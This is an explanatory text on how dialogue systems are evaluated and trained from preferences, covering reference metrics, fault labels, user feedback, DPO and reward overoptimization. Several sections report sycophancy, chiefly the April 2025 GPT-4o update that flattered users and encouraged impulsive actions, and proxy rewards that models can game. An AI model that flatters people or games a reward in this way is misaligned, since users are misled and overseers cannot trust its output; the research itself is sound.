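Unlike a translation, a reply in a conversation has no source text whose meaning it must keep. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who tells an emergency operator, "I would like to report a break-in." The operator could ask when it happened, whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still inside, or could promise to send someone. These replies are all good, but they all mean different things.

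Checks that help in translation are therefore of little use in dialogue. WALAR's word alignment checks for a counterpart to each source word, but "Is anyone hurt?" doesn't need to repeat anything the caller said. Even a perfect measure of meaning would only show that "Is anyone hurt?" and "When was this break-in?" are different questions.

A reply can have several purposes at once. A friend who failed a chemistry exam might want sympathy, a study plan or a change of subject, and may not know which. It might also only become clear later whether a reply was good. If an emergency operator starts by asking a caller when a break-in happened, the lost seconds matter only if the burglar is still in the house.

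### The single-reply problem

A log of a real conversation contains one reply at each point, and researchers long treated that reply as the reference. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested whether people give higher ratings to replies that are more similar to the reference. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies: one picked at random from elsewhere, three from dialogue systems and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5, and the team kept the ratings of 23 of them.

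The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. BLEU-4 is the usual form of BLEU, and BLEU-2 counts only single words and word pairs.

| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Average of the words' meaning vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

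No metric had a statistically significant correlation on Ubuntu. Even the 0.36 correlation on Twitter partly reflected features that don't affect meaning, since it fell to 0.20 when the team removed punctuation and very common words.

In one conversation, a speaker asks what to do tonight and a friend suggests a movie. The recorded reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." Another reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as sensible but gets a BLEU score of 0. Metrics that compare meanings using word vectors also failed. They gave a high score to a reply that included "i 'm just so happy for you" after someone wrote that they had never felt more sad. Liu, Lowe and colleagues suspect the score was high because "happy" was close in meaning to "welcome" in the recorded reply.

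With only 100 replies from each source, the study's correlations are rough estimates. The high agreement between the two halves of the raters may overstate how much individuals agree, because averaging over about a dozen people hides their differences and the replies ranged from random to human-written. People who can tell a sensible reply from a random one might still disagree about the four sensible replies to the break-in call.

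A related test treats the recorded reply as the right answer to a multiple-choice question. In Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, people had to pick out the recorded reply when it was mixed with four replies taken at random from other conversations. Paid online workers chose correctly 66% of the time for movie dialogue, 74% for Twitter and about 53% for Ubuntu. Eight people with computer science training scored 70%, 88% and 84%, respectively.

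Some of the failures were probably due to missing context, because movie dialogue often depends on what is on the screen. But Lowe and colleagues point out that a reply from another conversation may happen to be reasonable. Capable readers fail to match the answer key almost a third of the time, so it is a poor source of correctness labels.

### More replies per conversation

Because one reference reply may be too few, Gupta and colleagues paid online workers to write four more at each of 6,740 points in a collection of everyday conversations. Other workers rated 92% of a sample of the new replies as appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% for the original replies.

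The team then scored replies from four dialogue systems and a person, comparing each reply with the closest reference. Over 100 conversations, BLEU-2's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Every metric's correlation improved, but none reached 0.30. The gains were largest over the first three to five references and stopped at about eight.

Extra references helped more when comparing whole systems. With one reference, human replies had a lower average BLEU-2 score (0.051) than replies from three of the four systems. With several references, human replies scored highest, at 0.164 against 0.106 for the best system. That human score may be slightly inflated, because the same worker wrote all four extra replies to a conversation, including the human reply being tested.

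As with flawed reference translations, using several references helps rank systems but is much less useful for scoring individual replies, where a correlation of 0.21 is very weak.

The number of reference replies needed also varies with the question. Gupta and colleagues note that "Would you like to dance?" has fewer kinds of reply than "What did you do yesterday?" Answers to the second question depend on what each speaker did that day.

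### Marking specific faults

Many mistakes in conversation can be identified without a reference answer. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for four on Friday and asks whether the restaurant has parking. The assistant replies, "All done, your table for two is booked! What a wonderful evening you'll have!" The booking record shows that the number is wrong, and anyone reading the conversation can see that the assistant ignored the parking question. Users would differ on whether the reply's last sentence is charming or irritating.

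A judge can usually label a fault if it can be checked against something other than the judge's taste. A self-contradiction can be checked against the earlier conversation, a false statement against a reliable source, and a failed booking against the restaurant's records. There is no such record for tone, tact or interest. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since a judge can see that a person ignored a question, but the person may have done so on purpose to spare someone's feelings.

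Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, built a scheme around such faults. In ABC-Eval, an annotator reads a conversation and answers yes or no, for every chatbot reply, to questions such as these:

- Does the reply contradict something the chatbot said earlier?
- Does it contradict or misremember something the user said?
- Does it ignore what the user just said?
- Does it get a fact wrong?
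- Does it misunderstand or react badly to someone's emotions?

The 16 labels include some for good behaviour, such as using a fact accurately. The team collected 400 conversations, averaging 30 turns each, between students and four chatbots. Professional annotators labeled the conversations and also evaluated them in three better-known ways: rating each reply from 1 to 5, rating the whole conversation, and choosing the better of two conversations.

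A second annotator repeated the work on 100 conversations. Agreement was higher for most ABC-Eval labels than for most ratings and comparisons. Agreement also depended heavily on how the team organized the work. In an early trial, annotators kept up to nine labels in mind at once, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18. When the team split the labels into groups of one to four, alpha rose to 0.49. Part of that increase came from using more graduate-level annotators, but alpha among those annotators alone still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. These pilot figures are well below the usual 0.667 threshold.

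Training probably helped too. Annotators practised on three conversations for each task, saw where their answers differed from the team's, and could continue only if they made few mistakes on the last conversation. The instructions described insults as subjective and told annotators to consider whether most people would find the reply shockingly inappropriate. This rule can make annotators consistent, but it doesn't establish whether a particular user would be offended.

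The fault labels also distinguished chatbots better. The four chatbots formed six pairs. The self-contradiction label showed a significant difference in five pairs, compared with two for ratings of consistency and one for side-by-side judgements of consistency. Applying the final set of labels took a median of 15 minutes per conversation, compared with 20 minutes for rating every reply and 3 minutes for rating the whole conversation.

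About 10% of the chatbots' replies ignored the user, and 15–20% went against common sense. These rates are mainly of historical interest because the chatbots date from 2021 or earlier. As chatbots make fewer of these mistakes, fewer clear faults remain to label.

A conversation can also go wrong even when each reply would be acceptable in some other conversation. Finch and colleagues tried a chatbot that had done well at producing single empathetic replies. When a user mentioned starting work for the day, it wished them luck. It then answered "I'm not too worried about it" with "I am so happy for you!" and "So, what do you do for work?" with "I am sure you will do great!" Students rated its conversations 1.1 out of 5 on average, and the team dropped it from the main study. Labeling each reply without the conversation around it would miss much of what was wrong.

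A reply with no marked faults is also not necessarily good. "I see" is rarely contradictory, factually wrong or insulting, but a chatbot that said little else would be poor at conversation.

### Task success and dialogue quality

When a conversation has a practical goal, a judge can assess the result separately from how the assistant talks. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations in which the assistant had to use online tools. A language model played the user. Each conversation began with a vague request, such as asking when the "big game" was. The assistant had to find out what the user meant (in this example, a Lakers basketball game) and then handle two follow-up requests.

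Another model judged whether each request had succeeded. It also scored the conversation for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, and the team combined these scores into one quality score. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, succeeding on 69.6% of requests and 39.8% of complete conversations.

The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first for quality but second to last for success, at 56.3%. It made the fewest tool calls, which helped its efficiency score, and it wrote coherent answers whether or not they were what the user had asked for. In one conversation, it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality but failed all three requests. A developer who used the quality score as the reward could therefore train an assistant to write coherent answers that don't meet the user's request.

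Success was also easier to judge consistently. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.68 between the model judge and people for success and 0.53 for quality. But the success labels may be less reliable for follow-up requests, because the judge saw only the tool results from the current request. If an assistant correctly reused something it had looked up earlier, the judge might have found no evidence for it and marked the answer wrong. All nine models did worse on follow-up requests, and Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of the decline this explains.

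### The user's reaction

Most conversations have no booking record to check, but they do have a user, who knows things an outside judge doesn't. Only the friend who failed chemistry knows whether "I'm so sorry" was what they needed. Users also react without any payment, in numbers that no annotation project could match. The difficulty is that the same reaction can follow a good reply or a bad one:

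| Reaction | After a bad reply | After a good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The answer was false | The answer was true but unwelcome |
| Thumbs-up | The user believed a false answer | The answer helped |
| Correction | The assistant got the date wrong | The user misremembers the date |
| Rephrased question | The assistant misunderstood | The user now wants something slightly different |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user had what they needed |

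Some evidence suggests that users' ratings miss certain faults. The students in the ABC-Eval study rated their own conversations, and Finch and colleagues checked which of the annotators' labels predicted those ratings. Labels for replies that went against common sense were among the strongest predictors, and labels for contradictions and misread emotions also helped predict the ratings. Labels for correct and incorrect facts predicted them poorly. False facts were rare in at least one chatbot, which makes an effect harder to detect, but we would expect the same result if users often can't tell that a confident statement is false. Training on such ratings would do little to make a model more accurate.

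A written reaction can contain more than approval or disapproval. "No, I meant trains from Leeds" shows that the reply was wrong and what would have been right. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such reactions in WildChat and LMSYS, two large collections of conversations between people and chatbots. They then tested whether a model improves more when it is trained on the content of the feedback than when it is trained only on whether the feedback was positive or negative.

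Using the content of the feedback helped on MTBench, a set of short questions people designed to test chatbots, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Liu, Zhang and Choi conclude that the feedback is useful for understanding users but noisy as a signal to learn from. A user's complaint about a long answer may mention only one of several problems, much as a translation annotator can mark one error and miss another.

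The reactions can still be useful despite that result. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues instead that users supply information a model judge can't recover, and both can be true. As with noisy verifiers, random errors in the reactions should matter less than repeated ones. But most people like to hear that they are right, and at least that preference could produce repeated errors.

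### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version "aimed to please the user". It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI defending the idea on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company found that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

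A simple calculation shows how a useful signal can do this. In an invented example, a user plans to spend all their savings on a food truck. An honest reply points out the risks, and a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. Both rewards run from 0 to 1, and the second is the chance of a thumbs-up.

| Reply | Primary reward | Thumbs-up | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 60% weight |
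|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

If the honest reply is the good one, Youden's J for the ratings on this prompt is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so training on the ratings alone would teach the model to flatter. The primary reward outweighs the ratings until their share passes about 56%. Across all prompts, J might still be positive, because users also dislike false or useless answers.

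The thumbs-up data may not have been the only cause. Willison (2025), a blogger, highlights a passage in OpenAI's post saying that the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. The company didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up data.

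OpenAI's tests before the release also failed to stop it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, the automatic evaluations missed the problem. Some human testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but when OpenAI gave some users the new version and others the old one, users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it. Those trials couldn't independently check the training reward, because both relied on users' immediate reactions.

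Collecting more ratings wouldn't have solved this, and even if every rating had been perfectly honest, users would still have wanted different things. OpenAI had noted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all.

### Combined rewards for spoken conversation

Developers of newer dialogue systems often use different signals for different parts of the job. The Chinese company StepFun describes an example in its *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026). One version of the model transcribes speech, another reads text aloud and a third holds spoken conversations.

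Of the three tasks, only transcription has a correct text against which the team can count errors. To evaluate reading aloud, the team had listeners choose between two recordings, because scores for single recordings tend to vary between listeners. According to the report, naturalness and emotional fit in conversation have no single ground-truth target.

StepFun therefore trained the conversational version with two kinds of reward. Comparisons with a reference reply were the main signal and covered overall quality, including naturalness. Written criteria covered matters that are easier to specify, such as staying consistent from turn to turn and remaining faithful to what the user said earlier. (Fitting a model to people's comparisons, and turning criteria into scores, each bring problems of their own.)

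The company's *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains how one reward model can do both. Given the conversation so far, $H$, a new reply $y$ and a reference reply $y^{\text{ref}}$, it produces a judgement

$$g = R(H, y, y^{\text{ref}}; c),$$

where $c$ is a list of criteria. If the user asked for answers of one sentence, $c$ can include that requirement. If there is nothing definite to check, $c$ is empty and the model simply judges which reply is better. The reference serves as a point of comparison here, so a reply that differs from it can still win.

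The team trained on both kinds of judgement together. When it tried them in separate stages, the second stage damaged what the model had learned in the first.

StepFun adopted this method because of what it calls the "verifiable reward trap". It had trained its earlier audio models with rewards for correct answers to questions about recordings. According to the report, over long training the models became more accurate but also terse, mechanical and emotionally flat. The reward did not favour a pleasant correct answer over a curt one.

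Step-Audio-R1.5 scored 41.2% on a test of multi-turn spoken conversation, compared with 24.6% for its predecessor, and lost only about a point on spoken mathematics. The mixed reward may not be the only cause, because the team also changed the earlier stages of training and the report doesn't separate their effects. The tests also used written replies, so they couldn't show whether the model sounded more natural. StepAudio 2.5, which replies in speech, beat the next-best system by 10 points when people tried it in a mobile app, though other parts of its training may also have contributed.

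### Emotional support that changes with the conversation

A fixed mixture of rewards assumes that the same things matter throughout a conversation. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is wrong for emotional support, where someone may need comfort first and practical help later. Their method has a model write a new set of criteria at every turn, under three headings: understanding the person's situation, responding to their feelings, and helping them move forward. The model also gives each heading a weight. If $w_d$ is the weight of heading $d$ and $\bar{s}_d$ is the reply's average score on the criteria under it, the reward is

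$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\bar{s}_d.$$

Two possible replies to the friend who failed chemistry are "That must hurt after all the work you did" and "Let's plan your revision for June." The scores below are invented. Early in the conversation, the weights are 0.2 for understanding, 0.6 for feelings and 0.2 for moving forward. Later, the weight for feelings falls to 0.2 and the weight for moving forward rises to 0.6.

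| Reply | Understanding | Feelings | Moving forward | Reward early | Reward later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Plan | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Which of the two replies is better depends on the state of the conversation. This is the problem of missing context again, but here the reward can take that state into account.

Huang and colleagues first trained the model to choose weights using about 1,500 examples from existing support conversations. They then collected 2,800 pairs of replies, had three people judge each pair, and rewarded the model for writing criteria that favoured the reply most judges preferred. Before this second stage, understanding had the largest weight throughout the conversation. Afterwards, feelings had the largest weight in the early turns, and understanding overtook them at around the eighth turn. The weight on helping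 the person move forward remained small.

The team used the criteria to train a small Qwen model and tested it on SentientBench, where the assistant talks to simulated people whose emotions change during the conversation. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the model scored 91.4 out of 100. It scored 64.2 when trained with equal weights for the three headings, and 41.6 when trained with the same six criteria at every turn. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology compared its replies with those of two earlier systems, without knowing which system wrote each reply. They chose the new system's reply 51.5% of the time and each of the others about 24%.

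The criteria were far from reliable for judging individual replies. On 166 held-out pairs, the criteria scored the reply that people preferred higher in 59.4% of cases and lower in 29.1%, with ties in the rest. The share of whole conversations counted as successful also depended on the judge. It was 88.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 30.3% with GPT-5.5.

A simulated person's improved mood at the end of a conversation is also short-term feedback, and flattery could produce the same improvement. Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward may make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend watching for manipulation and over-reliance once people use the model.

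## Preferences in place of correctness labels

Several of the dialogue systems described earlier learned from preference labels, each recording which of two replies a person thought was better. The person does not have to draw a line between good and bad replies, which is hard when quality comes in degrees.

### From choices to scores

Most methods turn these choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ as

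$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Suppose "We'll see" has a score of 3 and "Time will tell" has a score of 2. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, the chance that a judge prefers "We'll see" is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 73%. The chance would be 88% if its score were higher by 2, and 50% if the scores were equal.

The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 103 and 102, or −7 and −8, give the same 73% as 3 and 2. Neither zero nor any other score therefore marks a point below which an output counts as an error. The constant added to the scores can also vary from prompt to prompt, so a translation with a score of 2 may be better than a translation of another sentence with a score of 5.

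Suppose a judge must choose between two translations of the medicine leaflet, "Take more than 2 tablets a day" and "Take more than 12 tablets a day". The judge would probably pick the first as less dangerous, and training would then reward a translation that could still harm someone. If another judge prefers "We'll see" to "We shall see", training penalizes a good translation. In both cases, the label records only which translation the judge preferred, not whether either is correct.

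A "no preference" answer between two translations doesn't show whether both were good or both were bad, as Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) note in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*.

### Learning from the losing output

To train a reward model on preferences, developers have it score the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$ of each pair, and minimize this loss:

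$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. The scaling factor is 0.27 if the model gave the winner a 73% chance, and 0.73 if it gave the winner a 27% chance. Developers can then use the model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, including for outputs that nobody has compared.

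Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) how to do without the separate reward model. They started from reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from a fixed earlier model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\pi$ is the best possible policy under it, the reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$ must be

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

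The term $Z(x)$ is very hard to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt. It therefore adds the same constant to the score of every output for that prompt, and constants make no difference in the Bradley–Terry model. Putting this reward into the earlier loss gives one that needs only the probabilities from the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

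Preference training makes the rejected output less likely relative to the preferred one, much as negative reinforcement makes a wrong answer less likely, even though no one has labeled the rejected output wrong.

The DPO loss depends only on how the winner's log-probability changes relative to the loser's, so it can fall even when the winner becomes less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the winner's log-probability by 2 and lowers the loser's by 5. The gap grows by 7, and the loss is about 0.40. If training instead lowers the winner's by 5 and the loser's by 12, the gap and the loss are the same, but the policy becomes about 150 times less likely to produce the winner. The lost probability goes to outputs that no judge has seen. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) report in *Smaug* that DPO can make winners less likely, especially when the two outputs differ by only a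 few words, as two translations of a sentence often do.

### When the reference is the worse translation

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate reference translations, even when its own translations are better. Suppose the reference for "Il faudrait rappeler le client demain" is "We must call back the client tomorrow", and the model already writes "Someone should call the client back tomorrow". Fine-tuning on the reference would teach the model to use "must", which is too strong. A preference label can instead rank the model's translation above the reference.

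Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) did this in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO). For each source sentence they collected three translations: the human reference, one from GPT-4 and one from their own model, ALMA. Two quality estimation programs scored all three. The translation with the highest score became the winner, the one with the lowest became the loser, and the team discarded the third. Their loss drops DPO's fixed earlier model and adds a second term:

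$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

The second term is the ordinary training loss on the winner. It discourages the outcome in the DPO example, where both outputs became less likely.

Trained with this method on about 22,000 source sentences, ALMA matched or outperformed GPT-4 and the competition winners on WMT tests from 2021 to 2023. These results come from automatic metrics, including the two used to choose the preferred translations, so some of the gain may reflect those metrics' biases. If a metric gives a high score to an English paraphrase that isn't a translation, as MetricX did, the paraphrase could rank above a good reference translation.

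The model learned less from losers made by deleting and swapping words in good translations than from real translations with low scores. This fits the finding that near misses, such as "salt water" for a chemical compound, are more useful than arbitrary wrong answers.

### Is comparing easier than rating?

Researchers have argued since the 1920s that people judge more reliably when they compare two things than when they rate each one alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticizes early projects for training language models on people's comparisons without evaluating how reliable they were.

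In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time with MQM, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. Three people judged each translation. The table shows how well they agreed about which of the two was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

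| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, one at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| MQM, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better one | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Annotators agreed hardly more when they only chose the better translation than when they marked errors in each one separately. Agreement rose considerably only when they saw both translations together and marked the errors. Song and colleagues say that the side-by-side formats didn't significantly increase agreement among experts. They had collected the one-at-a-time marks a year before the others, so the annotators' experience may have affected the comparison.

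Seeing both translations together made the marks much more consistent. When two translations contained the same error, annotators who saw them separately often marked it in one and missed it in the other. Seeing them together raised the share of such errors marked in the same place in both from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German. This removes false differences between translations, which explains why annotators declared more ties. Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than MQM.

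The 2018 study by Kreutzer and colleagues gives less support to comparisons. Sixteen students rated 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks on a scale from 1 to 5, and 14 students chose between the same translations in 400 pairs. The team trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the choices, and used each to improve a translation system with an initial BLEU score of 27.0.

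| Measure | Ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with their own earlier answers (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's correlation with closeness to the reference | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU after training | 28.1 | 27.8 |

People were more consistent with themselves when choosing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Agreement between raters rose to 0.28 when the team adjusted for some people giving higher scores than others. No similar adjustment exists for choices. The students found choosing slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 out of 10 for ease, against 4.8 for rating.

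Ratings also produced the better reward model. One reason may be that 800 translations yield 800 ratings per person but only 400 pairwise choices. Near-identical translations probably don't explain the low agreement, because the team picked pairs that differed clearly on an automatic measure. Still, the students said that choosing between two similarly bad translations was hard.

Comparisons appear to work better for model judges. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, produced eight translations of each text and had a language model compare every pair. A translation gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat, and the team submitted the one with the highest total. They tested this method on translations from the previous year that people had scored. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rankings correlated with people's at 0.22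 for Chinese and 0.31 for Russian, while the best quality estimation program reached 0.05 and 0.09. Gemini picked the translation with the highest human score 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

Wu and colleagues credit the comparisons, but they also replaced the older programs with Gemini as the judge. Gemini might have beaten those programs even if it had rated each translation separately.

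Comparing outputs also introduces an error that separate ratings avoid, because a judge may favour whichever output comes first. Reversing the order changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in about half the comparisons and Gemini 3.5 Flash's in 10–14%. Wu and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of models' judgement in research and engineering, counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders. A judge that always picks the first option would score 50% under ordinary marking but zero under this rule.

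Putting two translations side by side can help a judge notice differences, but choosing between them isn't automatically more reliable than rating them.

### Preferences that average over people

Critics object that preference training combines the judgments of people who want different things and hides their disagreement. If seven French speakers out of ten would say "tu" to the new colleague and three would say "vous", the difference between the two Bradley–Terry scores is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if all ten were unsure and each chose "tu" seven times out of ten.

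An output that most judges rank second can also get the highest combined score. Suppose a project tests three replies to the friend who failed chemistry: a joke, some comfort and a study plan. Six judges out of ten rank them in that order. The other four prefer the comfort, then the plan, then the joke. The joke beats each of the other replies by six votes to four, but the comfort beats the plan by ten to zero. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives scores of 1.54 for the comfort, 1.24 for the joke and 0 for the plan.

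*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this result by showing that preference training implicitly follows the Borda count, a voting system that gives an option points for every rival it beats on each voter's list. The comfort may well be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the scores don't show that four people in ten would rank the joke last.

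Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each output. A wide range for the joke would show developers that opinions differ. Soft labels also preserve this information. If the disagreement comes from missing context, such as whether the friend enjoys jokes, developers can add that context to the prompt. Otherwise, someone has to decide whose preference the policy should follow.

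### Length and flattery

Judges may also reward features that have little to do with quality, such as length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers with those of a fixed opponent. The same chatbot's win rate rose from 22.9% when it was asked for shorter answers to 64.3% when it was asked for longer ones. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report in *A Long Way to Go* that training with length as the only reward reproduced most of the improvement from a preference-based reward model.

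Length is easy to measure, so developers can correct for it. Dubois and colleagues estimated what the win rates would have been if both answers had been equally long, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Developers can also compare outputs of similar length, as Kreutzer and colleagues did in 2018. Neither method is perfect, because a longer answer sometimes wins by including something useful.

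Flattery is harder to correct because no program can simply count it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. The GPT-4o update of 2025 showed that this bias can affect a widely used product. Collecting more preferences from the same kind of judge won't help, because they will have the same bias. A fact-checker can label an answer's factual claims as correct or incorrect, but no such check exists for whether praise was deserved.

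### Optimizing a reward model too hard

A reward model may rank ordinary outputs well and still fail on the unusual ones that a policy learns to produce during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for people, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the policies' outputs with the large one. The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

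One of their methods was best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ outputs and the small reward model picks the one with the highest score. Their measure of optimization, $d$, is the square root of how far this choice moves the outputs from the policy's usual ones (the KL divergence). The gain in quality according to the large model closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

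where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO. With invented values of 1 and 0.2, picking the best of 10 outputs would gain 0.90 and the best of 100 would gain 1.18. The gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 outputs, then fall to 1.14 with 100,000. Beyond the peak, further searching finds more outputs that the small model overrates than outputs that are actually better.

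Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results in these experiments. Later researchers tried combining several reward models, so that an output has to satisfy all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that this greatly reduced the problem. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a more cautious conclusion, because reward models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

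DPO leaves out the reward model but still has the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality with DPO and related methods, sometimes before training had completed one pass through the preference data. The problem also persists in translation, where the WALAR team encountered it when using MetricX as the only reward. Developers can watch for the decline by having people or an independent metric check outputs during training, but the people or metric must not share the reward model's faults.

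### Research proposals as a hard case

Preferences work best when competent judges mostly agree on which option is better. In August 2026, *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested a task where judges often disagree, which is choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Baig and colleagues argue that human judgement still has to serve as the ground truth for such tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, barely above chance. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised preference, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

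The team built its benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was confident after discussion. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

This limits what even a perfect judge could score. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently identifies it with probability $q$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

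$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77,$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.87. A judge who always knew the better proposal would match the labels only 87% of the time. With the original agreement of 53%, the same judge would have scored about 62%, hardly distinguishable from a mediocre one.

Models did worse than the researchers. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the others ranged down to about 41%, with none of them clearly different from chance. When Fable 5 rated each proposal separately, it scored 58%, a difference of about two pairs. This is a fairer test of comparing proposals versus rating them than the WMT26 entry, because the same judge did both.

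Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. The team thinks future models could match researchers. With only 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little.

As with noisy verifiers, a judge that picks the better output 60% of the time could still be somewhat useful in training if its mistakes were random. But some of the models' mistakes in TASTE weren't random. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the research question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to restate the question instead of proposing better research.

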